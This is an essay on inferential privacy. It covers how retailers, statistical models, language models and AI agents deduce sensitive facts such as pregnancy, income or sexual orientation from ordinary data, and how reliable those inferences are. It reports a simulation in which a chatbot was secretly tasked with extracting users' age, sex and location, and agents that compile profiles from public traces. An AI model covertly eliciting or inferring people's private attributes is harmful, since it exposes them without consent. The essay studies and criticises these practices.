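# Inferential Privacy: What Becomes of Privacy When AI Can Deduce Intimate Facts from Ordinary Data

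## The problem: facts that were never disclosed

Informational privacy concerns what others know, or can find out, about a person. Histories of the subject, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry, usually begin in 1890. That year the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who disliked how cameras and newspapers intruded on private life, argued for a right "to be let alone". Many later writers have understood privacy as a person's control over who learns what about her.

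Inferential privacy concerns *inferences*, which are conclusions about a person that someone draws from other information, rather than facts the person disclosed. These conclusions are often about a *sensitive attribute*, a fact that people commonly want to keep to themselves or share with only a few others, such as an illness, a sexual orientation, a faith or a political belief. *Attribute inference* means estimating such an attribute for a particular person from data that does not state it. People have always made inferences like these about one another, but computers now make them about whole populations. Ogbogu argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (2026) that AI models can combine shopping, posts and conversation to reach sensitive conclusions about people who never disclosed those facts.

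### Four routes to a fact

Suppose that a woman called Ana is fourteen weeks pregnant and has told nobody. Her pregnancy could reach other people in four ways.

She could tell them. They could observe it, as a colleague would who saw an ultrasound print in her bag. Someone who properly holds the information could let it leak, as when her clinic posts a letter to the wrong address or emails a whole address book instead of one person (a mishap Rubel (2011) uses as an example in *The Particularized Judgment Account of Privacy*). Or somebody could infer it.

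When Ana tells, a colleague looks or a clinic blunders, the fact or a record of it moves from one place to another. Inference needs no record of the fact. In *Tell me something new*, the legal scholars Custers and Vrabec (2024) distinguish between data that an organisation obtains from a person, directly or indirectly, and data that it generates about her. They point out that generated data may be news even to her. For example, few people know their statistical life expectancy, though an insurer may have a figure for it.

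Rubel argues that inference alone can reduce a person's privacy. In Rubel's example, a man knows that an acquaintance suffers from fatigue, sleeplessness and nausea, and later learns that these symptoms together indicate chronic fatigue syndrome. She has disclosed nothing more, but in Rubel's view she now has less privacy about her health because he can make a more specific judgment about it.

Ana shops with a store card, and in the past few weeks she has bought a large bottle of unscented lotion and some calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements. Her latest public photo shows her at a birthday dinner, where she is the one drinking water. She has also asked an online running group about gentler routes. None of these ordinary details mentions a pregnancy, and each has many other possible explanations. The lotion and the supplements come from a real case.

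### Target and the pregnancy score

In 2002 two marketers at Target, the American discount chain, asked a newly hired statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could work out which customers were pregnant, even if a customer did not want the company to know. Duhigg (2012) tells the story in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times article. Target wanted to know because most people shop by habit, and few events disrupt those habits as much as having a child. Birth records are usually public, so retailers write to parents once a baby is born. Target wanted to reach them before its competitors did, in the second trimester.

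The company already linked each regular shopper's purchases to an identification number. Pole needed a group of women whose due dates he knew, and Target's baby-shower registry supplied one, since the women on it had given their dates willingly. (Statisticians call known answers used to build or test a model the *ground truth*.) He could then look at what these women bought as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. In the first twenty weeks they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc, and close to delivery they bought scent-free soap and extra-large bags of cotton balls. About 25 products, taken together, let Pole give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He ran the calculation on every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

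The women on the registry disclosed a fact only about themselves, but their disclosures let Target estimate the same fact about women who had told it nothing. Ana would have had no say in this, however discreet she was.

In the best-known part of the story, Duhigg reports that a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis about a year after Pole built the model. He was angry that his daughter, who was still in high school, had received coupons for cribs and baby clothes. The manager apologised, and called a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August.

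The evidence for the model itself is quite good. Pole described the project at an industry conference in October 2010, and Duhigg interviewed him. The evidence for the story about the father is weaker, since it rests on one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. In response to a summary of Duhigg's reporting, Target said that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but it declined to identify the inaccuracies. Even if the man and his daughter are real, nothing in the article links her coupons to Pole's list. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reprints an account by Eric Siegel, the conference organiser who had invited Pole to speak and later introduced him to Duhigg. Siegel calls the connection unsubstantiated. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020), a critique preserved in the AI Incident Database, adds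 that if Target had mailed maternity coupons at random, some would still have reached pregnant teenagers whose fathers did not know about the pregnancy.

Even if the story is true, it doesn't show how accurate the model was. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst interviewed in *Big Data* (Harford, 2014), points out that nobody hears about the women who received the coupons but were not pregnant. The 87 percent figure that Duhigg prints is for "Jenny Ward" of Atlanta, a shopper whom a Target employee made up to illustrate the method.

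One of the sceptics' arguments is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that Target was already disguising its baby offers by the time of the scene in the shop. Target came to mix these offers with advertisements for lawn mowers and wineglasses so that pregnant women would not feel spied on, though Fung suspects the reason was that many of the recipients were not pregnant. Piatetsky infers that such a mailing would hardly have alarmed a father. But Duhigg says Target began the practice only after some women had reacted badly to earlier mailings, and he does not say whether the change came before or after the scene in the shop.

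The anecdote has grown in the retelling. A Forbes headline stated as fact that Target had worked out the pregnancy before the father did. Harford, while debunking the story, says the daughter bought unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, although Duhigg mentions none of her purchases. The AI Incident Database's *Target* page moves the family to Atlanta, apparently through confusion with Jenny Ward. The privacy scholar Solove (2026) still introduces the subject with the story, including the father's part in it, in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*.

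His story is hearsay, but the problem doesn't depend on it. A company wanted to know something its customers had not disclosed, looked for it in purchases they had made openly, and trusted the result enough to spend money on it.

### Control, access and appropriate flow

Whether Target took anyone's privacy away depends on what privacy is, and philosophers do not agree. Three ideas matter most here.

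According to the *control account*, privacy (or the right to it) is control over information about oneself, or over access to that information. In Alan Westin's classic 1967 version, people should determine for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others.

According to the *access account*, a person loses privacy only when someone actually accesses their personal information, regardless of who controlled it beforehand. Ruth Gavison described the limiting case, in which a person is completely inaccessible to others and so has perfect privacy.

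Helen Nissenbaum's account, *contextual integrity*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, meaning flow that follows the legitimate norms of the social context. For example, Ana may properly tell her midwife that she is pregnant, but the midwife may not properly tell Ana's employer.

Someone can be free from others' access without controlling it. Rubel imagines an admirer who sends heartfelt letters to a film star, who never opens them. The admirer has no control over whether she reads them, but he surely has more privacy than if she had. Similarly, a doctor who steps out of the examination room gives a family privacy that they don't control, since she can walk back in. These cases favour defining privacy by access rather than control. The access view has trouble, however, with someone who has fallen into a crevasse. He is completely inaccessible, but it would be odd to say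 he enjoys privacy.

### Losing privacy and suffering a wrong

Pole told Duhigg that "even if you're following the law, you can do things where people get queasy". Queasiness may be a sign that a person has lost some privacy, but it does not show that anyone has violated her right to it. The claim about loss describes a relation between people, while the claim about violation is a moral one, and either can be true without the other.

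People often lose privacy without any violation of their rights. If Ana tells her sister something private, she has a little less privacy but no complaint. In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, the philosopher Munch offers two cases of violation without loss. In one, a man hides a camera in somebody's house and never watches the footage. In the other, a woman reads a friend's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Munch uses a version of the access account on which people lose privacy about a fact when someone else comes to know it or rationally believe it. Neither victim has lost privacy in this sense, since neither intruder has learned anything, but both intruders still seem to have violated a right.

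The diary case bears on the women whom Pole's model wrongly picked out. If only truths count, a woman who was not pregnant lost no privacy when Target scored her as pregnant. Rubel thinks that falsehoods can count. Suppose a hospital attaches a stranger's medical history to a patient's name and releases it, and the mistake flatters her by leaving out a condition she wanted to hide. She prefers this record to the true one, but she can still object that the hospital released her record at all. It is a good example, though one could reply that she minds the hospital's willingness to release records, which is a complaint about her rights more than evidence that she lost privacy.

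The distinction matters for inference because someone can accept that an inference reduces a person's privacy and still deny that it wrongs them. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) holds that anyone who has information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy, but he leaves open the possibility that the inference still diminishes privacy.

### The puzzle

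The difficulty for the control account fits into four lines.

1. Privacy is control over what others know about us.
2. People can control only what they disclose.
3. Much of what they want to hide follows from what they disclose.
4. So control over disclosure is not control over what others know.

If that is right, Ana can choose exactly what she discloses and to whom, and still lack privacy about her pregnancy. Solove makes the same point about laws that rely on notice and consent. Target's customers thought they were revealing only that they bought soap and lotion.

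"Disclosure" here includes paying by card and appearing in a photo, so Ana could disclose less by paying cash and staying away from birthday dinners. But this gives her little control over what AI can infer about her. To do it selectively, she would have to know which traces reveal private facts, and Solove points out that people keep discovering new things that AI can infer. Without that knowledge, she would have to hide nearly everything.

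The word "follows" is more open to challenge. Buying lotion and zinc is evidence of pregnancy but does not prove it. If a probable guess is not knowledge, then perhaps Target never knew whether the women on its list were pregnant, and they kept their control over what others *know*. This would preserve the literal claim of the control account but partly defeat its purpose, since Target sends the coupons either way.

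Some philosophers would give up the concept of privacy. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, over property and over one's own person, and Raymond Geuss added that the goods people call "privacy" have little to do with one another. On this approach, we should ask what harm Ana might suffer, perhaps manipulation or a lost promotion, and object to that. Thomas Scanlon replied to Thomson that people have a special interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion, and that this interest unites the rights in the cluster.

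Those who define privacy as control can keep that definition but change what is controlled. Andrei Marmor argues that the underlying interest is in having reasonable control over how we present ourselves to others. On this view, Ana's privacy depends on whether she can still decide when to present herself at work as an expectant mother. Alternatively, the law could give her some control over the inferences themselves, though Custers and Vrabec find that European data protection law does so unevenly. On their reading, she could have the inference that she is pregnant erased but not corrected.

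On Nissenbaum's approach, the opening premise is false. What matters is the flow of information, and whether the norms of shopping allow a marketing department to turn a record of purchases into a guess about a customer's health.

Another possibility is to restrain whoever draws the inference. Munch proposes that every violation of the right to privacy can be described as inquiry, which means taking steps towards answering a question, and he says inference can be one of those steps. Pole's colleagues asked him a question about women's pregnancies and he set about answering it, so Target was certainly inquiring. But Munch offers inquiry only as a necessary condition for a violation, and plenty of inquiry is harmless. Mainz would say that Target's inquiry violated no one's right to privacy, provided that the company had obtained its data legitimately.

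## How a system gets from ordinary traces to an intimate fact

Pole found a pattern among the women on Target's baby-shower registry, who had disclosed their due dates, and applied it to shoppers who had not. Many systems still work this way, but newer ones can work without a registry. A large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text) can pick up clues about someone from what they write. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as web search) can gather facts from different sources and reach a conclusion that none of them contains.

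### Patterns learned from people who disclosed

The best-known academic example of Pole's method used Facebook. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) recorded which pages and posts more than 58,000 volunteers had Liked. They used the volunteers' demographic profiles and psychological test results as ground truth.

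The calculation starts from a large table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 55,000 Likes. A cell holds a 1 if that person clicked that Like and a 0 otherwise. As *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* recounts, the researchers used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to compress the 55,000 columns into 100. Roughly speaking, each of the new columns measures a taste that shows up in many Likes at once. A regression then finds the weights *b* that best fit the known answers:

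score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here x₁ to x₁₀₀ are one person's values in the 100 columns. The formula estimates the attribute from these values alone, even for someone who never disclosed it.

The links don't have to make sense. According to a news release from the University of Cambridge, liking curly fries correlated with a high IQ, and liking a page called "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are" correlated with not smoking. People can't guard against this sort of inference by thinking about what a Like means.

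The study's headline figures are famous and often misread. According to the abstract, the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88 percent of cases, between African Americans and white Americans in 95 percent, and between Democrats and Republicans in 85 percent. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later paper, restates this as an ability to predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases". But the figures are for the *area under the curve* (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks people:

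AUC = P(a person with the attribute scores higher than a person without it)

An AUC of 0.88 means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, there is an 88 percent chance that the gay man has the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Comparing two such men is easier than labeling a single stranger, because each pair is known to contain exactly one gay man. Labeling a stranger requires a cut-off score, and the share of correct labels depends on that cut-off and on how common the attribute is. If 5 percent of the men in a group are gay, a rule that labels everybody straight is right 95 percent of the time, although its AUC is only 0.5.

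The method is less accurate for traits that come in degrees. For the five main dimensions of personality, the correlation between prediction and test score lay between 0.29 and 0.43. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of at most 0.43 between income and a prediction from Likes and status updates. At that level, the prediction accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in income. It would help an advertiser who wants a slightly richer audience, but it is a poor guide to what any one person earns.

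### Clues in ordinary writing

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that a language model can do without the volunteers. In their best-known example, someone on a forum complains about an intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane, and the manoeuvre is a speciality of Melbourne. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, named the city and gave that reason. Other remarks narrow the writer down further. A bra size suggests a woman, and a memory of watching *Twin Peaks* after school suggests someone who was a teenager in the early 1990s. (The researchers made up the comments, modelling them on real ones.)

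The method still depends on other people's disclosures, but in bulk. GPT-4 could link hook turns to Melbourne only because its training text contained many remarks by people who had already linked the two. Nobody has to recruit volunteers, choose an attribute in advance or fit any weights any longer. The same model will try to infer any attribute from any text, so a curious neighbour can use the method as well as a retailer with a statistics department.

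The researchers sampled 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, all from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling eight attributes where they could. Then they had nine models infer the attributes from the comments, with three guesses at each. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (98 percent) and place of birth (93 percent), and worst on education (68 percent) and income (63 percent). The researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time.

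The 85.5 percent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, because nobody asked the Reddit users for the right answers. The researchers also tested the models only on labels they were at least quite certain of. That left 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes. So the figure measures how often GPT-4 found a fact that a person could find too, not how often it would be right about the income of any given Reddit user. On the other hand, the humans could see the name of each forum (one for Houston, say) and use a search engine, while GPT-4 had only the comments.

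The study is good evidence that language models can infer personal facts from clues, but none of the eight attributes it tested was an illness, a religion, a sexual orientation or a political belief. It therefore doesn't show how well models infer the facts people most want to hide.

A chatbot can draw out clues through conversation. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 played a friendly companion whose hidden task was to learn each user's age, sex and place of residence. GPT-4 also played the users, under instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59 percent of the time.

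Newer chatbots can make such inferences from a handful of everyday questions. In April 2026 The Straits Times invented a man called Marcus, imagined what he might ask a chatbot, and gave only those questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three correctly identified many of his attributes, including his age, job, ethnicity and emotional state. This is more a demonstration than a test, because the newspaper invented both Marcus and his questions. It also reported a March 2026 study in which AI used posts with no openly political content to work out how people vote.

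### What a phone reveals

In September 2026, Radway, Robert and colleagues asked people whether inferences like these were true of them (*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, 2026). They paid 465 American adults to install an app called Priva-See on their own phones and give it access to some of their photos, contacts and calendar entries, along with their current location. Language models searched this material for signs of sensitive matters such as health, politics and relationships. The system then selected five inferences for each participant to rate.

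Participants rated 48.8 percent of the inferences accurate and another 16.7 percent somewhat accurate. They rated 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate, and most of the rest somewhat inaccurate. About 42 percent of the inferences concerned location or money. Medical conditions made up 8.5 percent, religion 4.5 percent, politics 2.4 percent and sexual orientation 1.4 percent.

The models also had to give reasons for their inferences, and the evidence they cited varied in quality. In one case, the model inferred that a phone's owner was probably a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because organisation names in the contact list included a term common in that church, which is a fairly good clue. In another, it inferred that someone was probably a Democrat from the neighbourhood's voting history, which is evidence about the neighbours rather than the person. A third of the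 inaccuracies that participants described were about income, and the researchers give the example of a model inferring that someone is rich because the area is.

Many of the inferences extended beyond the phone's owner. Nearly a quarter were about "the user or someone close to them", and about a tenth concerned family or a relationship. One participant confirmed an inference that they, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition, though the child had not consented. In another case, the system mistook a participant for a keen rider because of a photo of the participant's daughter with a horse.

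The 48.8 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. A claim about "you or someone close to you" is easier to get right than a claim about one person, and a suburban homeowner with a "moderate to high income level" could describe almost anyone in a suburb. At the other extreme, the system once produced a participant's car insurance policy number, which is very specific, but a system would get such a number by copying it from a document, and that is hardly inference. Only the participants judged accuracy, so someone with a false picture of themselves or a secret to protect could have marked a true inference as wrong.

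Radway and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. They used two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta that is now much weaker than the best models, and limited the app to ten photos per person and about three minutes of computing. A company that used more photos and more computing time would surely do better. But even a better model can't find evidence that isn't on the phone, so some errors would probably remain.

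Participants felt somewhat or very comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate inferences but only 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, they usually said it was because the subject was private. After the study, participants were less comfortable giving apps access to each of the four kinds of data, with the largest drop for photos. About 52 percent said they would change what they allow apps to see, and 28 percent said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing. These are only stated intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that people in a privacy study may exaggerate their concern.

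### Conclusions that appear in no single source

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between inferring an attribute from data that someone supplies and aggregating public facts scattered across the web. Priva-See is an example of inference from supplied data, since each participant handed over the contents of a phone. An agent that aggregates public facts can begin with little more than a name. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy that Mireshghallah and Li counted from 2016 to 2025, 8 percent dealt with inference, aggregation or leaks by agents. Most of the rest dealt with the memorisation of training data and the protection of chats.

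Aggregation is powerful because several weak clues can together be strong evidence. A shop knows that Ana bought lotion, her friends know that she drank water, and a running group knows that she asked about gentler routes. Suppose that each of these clues is three times as common among pregnant women as among other women, and that the three are independent. Any one of them triples the odds that she is pregnant, and all three together multiply the odds by 27. Real clues are seldom independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, someone who has all three can conclude that Ana is pregnant, while the shop, her friends and the running group each have little reason to.

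Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent called IcebergExplorer to test how much can be inferred from ordinary traces. They sort its findings into three layers: facts that a page states outright, facts that a single source implies, and conclusions that require combining several sources. One participant had posted from cafés around a workplace in one city, from a second city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. No single post was sensitive, but the agent worked out the participant's weekly commute, where the family home was, and roughly how wealthy they were. The participant confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked.

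In the main test, published in May 2026, the agent profiled 30 computer scientists who had consented, starting with each person's name and main affiliation. The researchers checked every fact by hand and compared the results with those of three doctoral students who did the same job.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
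| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Three doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A full profile cost less than three dollars with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract gives an accuracy of more than 90 percent within ten minutes, but the most accurate run took twenty. The run with GPT-4o finished within ten minutes, but the model refused to profile 30 percent of the people.

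GPT-4o's ordinary search was about as accurate as the IcebergExplorer agent's best run. The agent's main advantage was that it found roughly ten times as many facts. Without web access, the models got almost nothing right, so the facts came from the web rather than from the models' training.

The 93 percent figure pools all three layers, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of intimate inferences alone. Many of the facts were accomplishments or details of someone's online presence, which an agent can look up. Academics also have unusually large public records, with publication lists, university pages and personal sites. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, as a near worst case. In a second study, they used GPT-4.1 to profile 30 volunteers of mixed ages and occupations, who then checked the results. The agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and 92 percent were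 right. So the method isn't confined to academics, although this figure pools the layers too. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones are now available.

Agents can also attach a name to anonymous writing. The Straits Times reports that Tianshi Li, who co-wrote *Position*, used an off-the-shelf AI tool to try to identify the scientists in anonymised interviews published by the AI company Anthropic. She succeeded for a quarter of the interviews that mentioned specific papers. In a separate project, researchers at ETH Zurich and Anthropic used AI to match anonymous users of the forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles, and it correctly identified about two-thirds of them. A name isn't usually a sensitive attribute, but it connects everything in the anonymous writing to a known person.

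Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how severe an invasion each layer would be if a stranger did the searching. The ratings rose from layer to layer, and people objected most to conclusions drawn from several sources. But when asked whether investigating public information is an invasion of privacy at all, they gave answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Many respondents seem to have minded the conclusion more than the searching. Their objection conflicts with Mainz's view that people may infer anything from information they legitimately hold, though a survey can't settle whether they have a right to object.

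### Traces that assistants leave behind

People create new traces when they use AI assistants. When someone asks an assistant to plan a trip, it sends requests, called *tool calls*, to outside services such as maps or booking sites. Each service sees the calls it receives but not the user's conversation with the assistant. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what such a service could infer about the user.

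The researchers generated 1,000 fictional users to match population statistics, gave each one 17 attributes, and had an agent carry out four tasks for each, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. A language model then tried to recover the attributes from the agent's tool calls. It guessed 18 percent of them correctly without seeing any calls, 26 percent with the calls from one task, and 33 percent with all four tasks linked to the same user. Most of the useful evidence was in the content of the requests, such as places and search terms. A record of only which tools the agent used, and in what order, did not help. Only 35 of 16,000 guesses at exact identifiers (names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers) were right.

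More expensive models barely improved on this. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached 28 percent on single tasks. This suggests that the evidence limited the results more than the models' skill did. It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to real life. The language model that wrote each user's tasks could see the whole profile, so the clues reflect what a language model expects such a person to ask for. Real people may be less typical and harder to profile.

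Many assistants now keep notes on earlier conversations. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied how this memory affects users. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from American census records, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. One version of the assistant consulted its notes during conversations, and the other only kept them. A model then tried to infer the attributes from the notes. By the later conversations, it could infer more about users whose assistant consulted its notes, and the gap generally widened over time.

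This happens because of a feedback loop, which requires no bad intentions. Suppose a user mentions that her shifts have changed, and the assistant saves this. In a later conversation, it assumes she works shifts, and she confirms this and adds a detail, which it also saves. More than a third of the responses from the assistant with memory carried forward a detail from an earlier conversation. When the researchers removed every mention of an attribute from the assistant's responses, later disclosures of that attribute fell by about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict, so each mention also made further mentions more likely. A serious limitation is that a language model played the users, though a pilot with eight real people had results in the same direction.

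The most troubling result came from a version of the experiment in which the simulated users were instructed not to state or confirm any of their attributes. Those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards "uninsured", which made it right more often about people without insurance and wrong more often about people with it. Ana could similarly reveal her pregnancy by refusing to talk about it, and a colleague who isn't pregnant but dislikes the question could be labelled pregnant too.

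## How far such inferences can be trusted

When a system labels a woman pregnant, the chance that it is right depends on how good its evidence is and how common pregnancy is among the women it examines.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a shop runs a test like Pole's on 10,000 customers. The base rate is 2 percent, so 200 of them are pregnant. The test catches 80 percent of the pregnant women and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other customers, so the shop gets a list of 650 names, of whom 160 are pregnant and 490 are not. If Ana is on the list, the probability that she is pregnant is 160/650, or about 25 percent. This is the test's *positive predictive value*, the share of the people it flags who have the attribute. About three-quarters of the list is wrong because customers who aren't pregnant outnumber those who are by 49 to 1.

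Odds make it easier to add further clues. A base rate of 2 percent means odds of 1 to 49. A clue's *likelihood ratio* is its frequency among people with the attribute divided by its frequency among people without it. For the shopping test, that is 80/5, or 16. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The odds that Ana is pregnant therefore rise from 1:49 to 16:49, which is again a probability of 25 percent. A clue of this strength, used alone, would be wrong about most of the women it flagged. But if her photos and her posts in the running group each supply another clue with a likelihood ratio of 16, and all three clues are independent, the probability climbs to 84 percent when the photos are added and 99 percent when the posts are added too.

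Independence is a strong assumption, though. Many of the 490 wrongly flagged customers may be health-conscious women who take supplements, and they may also be more likely to drink water at a party. Suppose the photos wrongly flag 40 percent of these 490 customers, rather than the usual 5 percent. For women already on the list, the photos then have a likelihood ratio of only 80/40, or 2, because the photos and purchases partly reflect the same habits. The right-hand columns below assume that the posts overlap with the other clues to the same degree.

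| Evidence about Ana | Odds, independent clues | Probability | Odds, overlapping clues | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:49 | 2% | 1:49 | 2% |
| Purchases | 16:49 | 25% | 16:49 | 25% |
| Purchases and photos | 256:49 | 84% | 32:49 | 40% |
| Purchases, photos and posts | 4,096:49 | 99% | 64:49 | 57% |

If each of Ana's clues tripled the odds, three independent clues would raise the probability from 2 percent to only 36 percent. But a shop can improve its results by choosing whom to test. In a group where 10 percent of the women are pregnant, the shopping test alone would be correct for 64 percent of the women it flagged.

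### Does everything reveal everything?

If enough weak clues can add up to near-certainty, and people leave thousands of traces, perhaps nobody can keep anything hidden. The legal scholars Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet consider this possibility in "What If Everything Reveals Everything?", a chapter in *Big Data Is Not a Monolith* (edited by Sugimoto, Ekbia and Mattioli, 2016). The extreme version is that "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual".

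Solove makes a slightly weaker claim. He holds that AI can readily infer sensitive data from combinations of ordinary data, which makes it "nearly impossible" to decide which data should count as sensitive. He cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes ranging from religion to social class. The overview shows how many attributes researchers have tried to infer, but not how reliably they can infer them. Solove also misreads the AUC figures from Kosinski's Facebook study as the share of people whose party or race the model identified correctly.

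In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) oppose what they call "privacy nihilism". Some people draw this conclusion from such claims, reasoning that if AI can infer everything from everything, privacy law and theory should stop distinguishing between kinds of data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many of the most striking demonstrations rely on *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are unrelated to it.

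They argue that this starts when developers collect whatever data is easy to get, rather than looking for the data most likely to answer their question. To infer political orientation, for instance, developers gather everything in the profiles of users who state a party, and let the model find whatever correlates with it.

Developers can also choose the ground truth for convenience. Some companies pay workers to sort photos of people into a fixed list of races and settle disagreements by majority vote, so the model learns the workers' most common impression. When developers evaluate the model, they treat a higher score as better without asking what it measures. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention a model that guesses with 72 percent accuracy from a face whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican, and ask whether that is enough to say it works.

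Their main example is a 2017 study of depression. Researchers paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, used the answers to classify each worker as depressed or healthy, and trained a model to tell the two groups apart by the colours of their Instagram photos. They concluded that photos contain "markers of depression". But the model learned to predict a questionnaire result, which a doctor would use to diagnose depression only alongside interviews, examinations and a medical history.

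The gap is even wider in what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call *proxy hopping*, where a model infers one thing in order to infer another. In one study, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred an emotion from the movement. Errors can build up. If each step is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64 percent of the time.

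This is a good reply to anyone who sells the photo model as a diagnostic tool, but I think it sets too high a standard for the model when the concern is privacy. An insurer can profit if photo colours correlate even weakly with future claims, without understanding depression as a clinician does. Pole likewise didn't need to explain why pregnant women buy cotton balls. It matters more whether the correlation is real and holds for people outside the study.

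### Faces and sexual orientation

Both questions came up in a dispute over a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, the psychologist who had led the Facebook study. They took 35,326 photos from an American dating website, used face-recognition software to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a model to infer sexual orientation from the numbers. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time; the figure for women was 71 percent. With five photos of each person, the figures rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women.

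Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that about half the people in Wang and Kosinski's sample were gay, a far higher share than in the general population. They imagine a test that correctly classifies 90 percent of gay people and 90 percent of straight people. If 4 percent of the population is gay, only 27 percent of the people the test flags as gay actually are. They add that nothing in Wang and Kosinski's results suggests that more than half of the people their model flagged in the general population would be gay.

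How far such an inference can be trusted depends on how many people the model flags. In an author's note on *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang describe a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, whom a model ranks with an AUC of 0.91.

| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Positive predictive value | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
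| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 61 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 47 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 23 |

With Gelman's base rate of 4 percent, the same cut-off scores would give about 83, 65 and 33 percent. So even with a low base rate, someone who wants a short list of likely targets can get a fairly accurate one, though it will miss most gay men. But these figures assume that the model works as well on the general population as on the people in the study.

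Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay and straight faces differ in shape, perhaps because of hormones before birth, but there is reason to doubt this. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell attributed the differences to grooming and style. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, then tried to tell from the answers alone which of two women was a lesbian. If only one wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and otherwise they tossed a coin. This was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six questions about things like makeup, hair length and glasses raised the figure to 70 percent, almost as high as the 71 percent Wang and Kosinski's model got from a single photo. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51 percent of the time.

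They also suspected that straight men hold the camera lower, which makes the jaw look larger. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, found no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation, which counts against this part of their explanation. But Leuner's model trained on heavily blurred photos still scored 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women, so at least some of the information must come from something cruder than fine facial detail, such as colour or brightness. Kosinski and Wang count Leuner's study as a successful replication, along with *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022).

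A more serious doubt about the original figures comes from an anonymous psychologist's reanalysis of the data Wang and Kosinski had posted, which Gelman (2024) published in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. In that reanalysis, shuffling the data and repeating the procedure for selecting photos brought every AUC below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the work, and Wang and Kosinski had altered the posted data slightly to protect people's identities. Since Leuner obtained similar results from other photos, dating photos probably do carry information about sexual orientation, but the exact figures are less certain.

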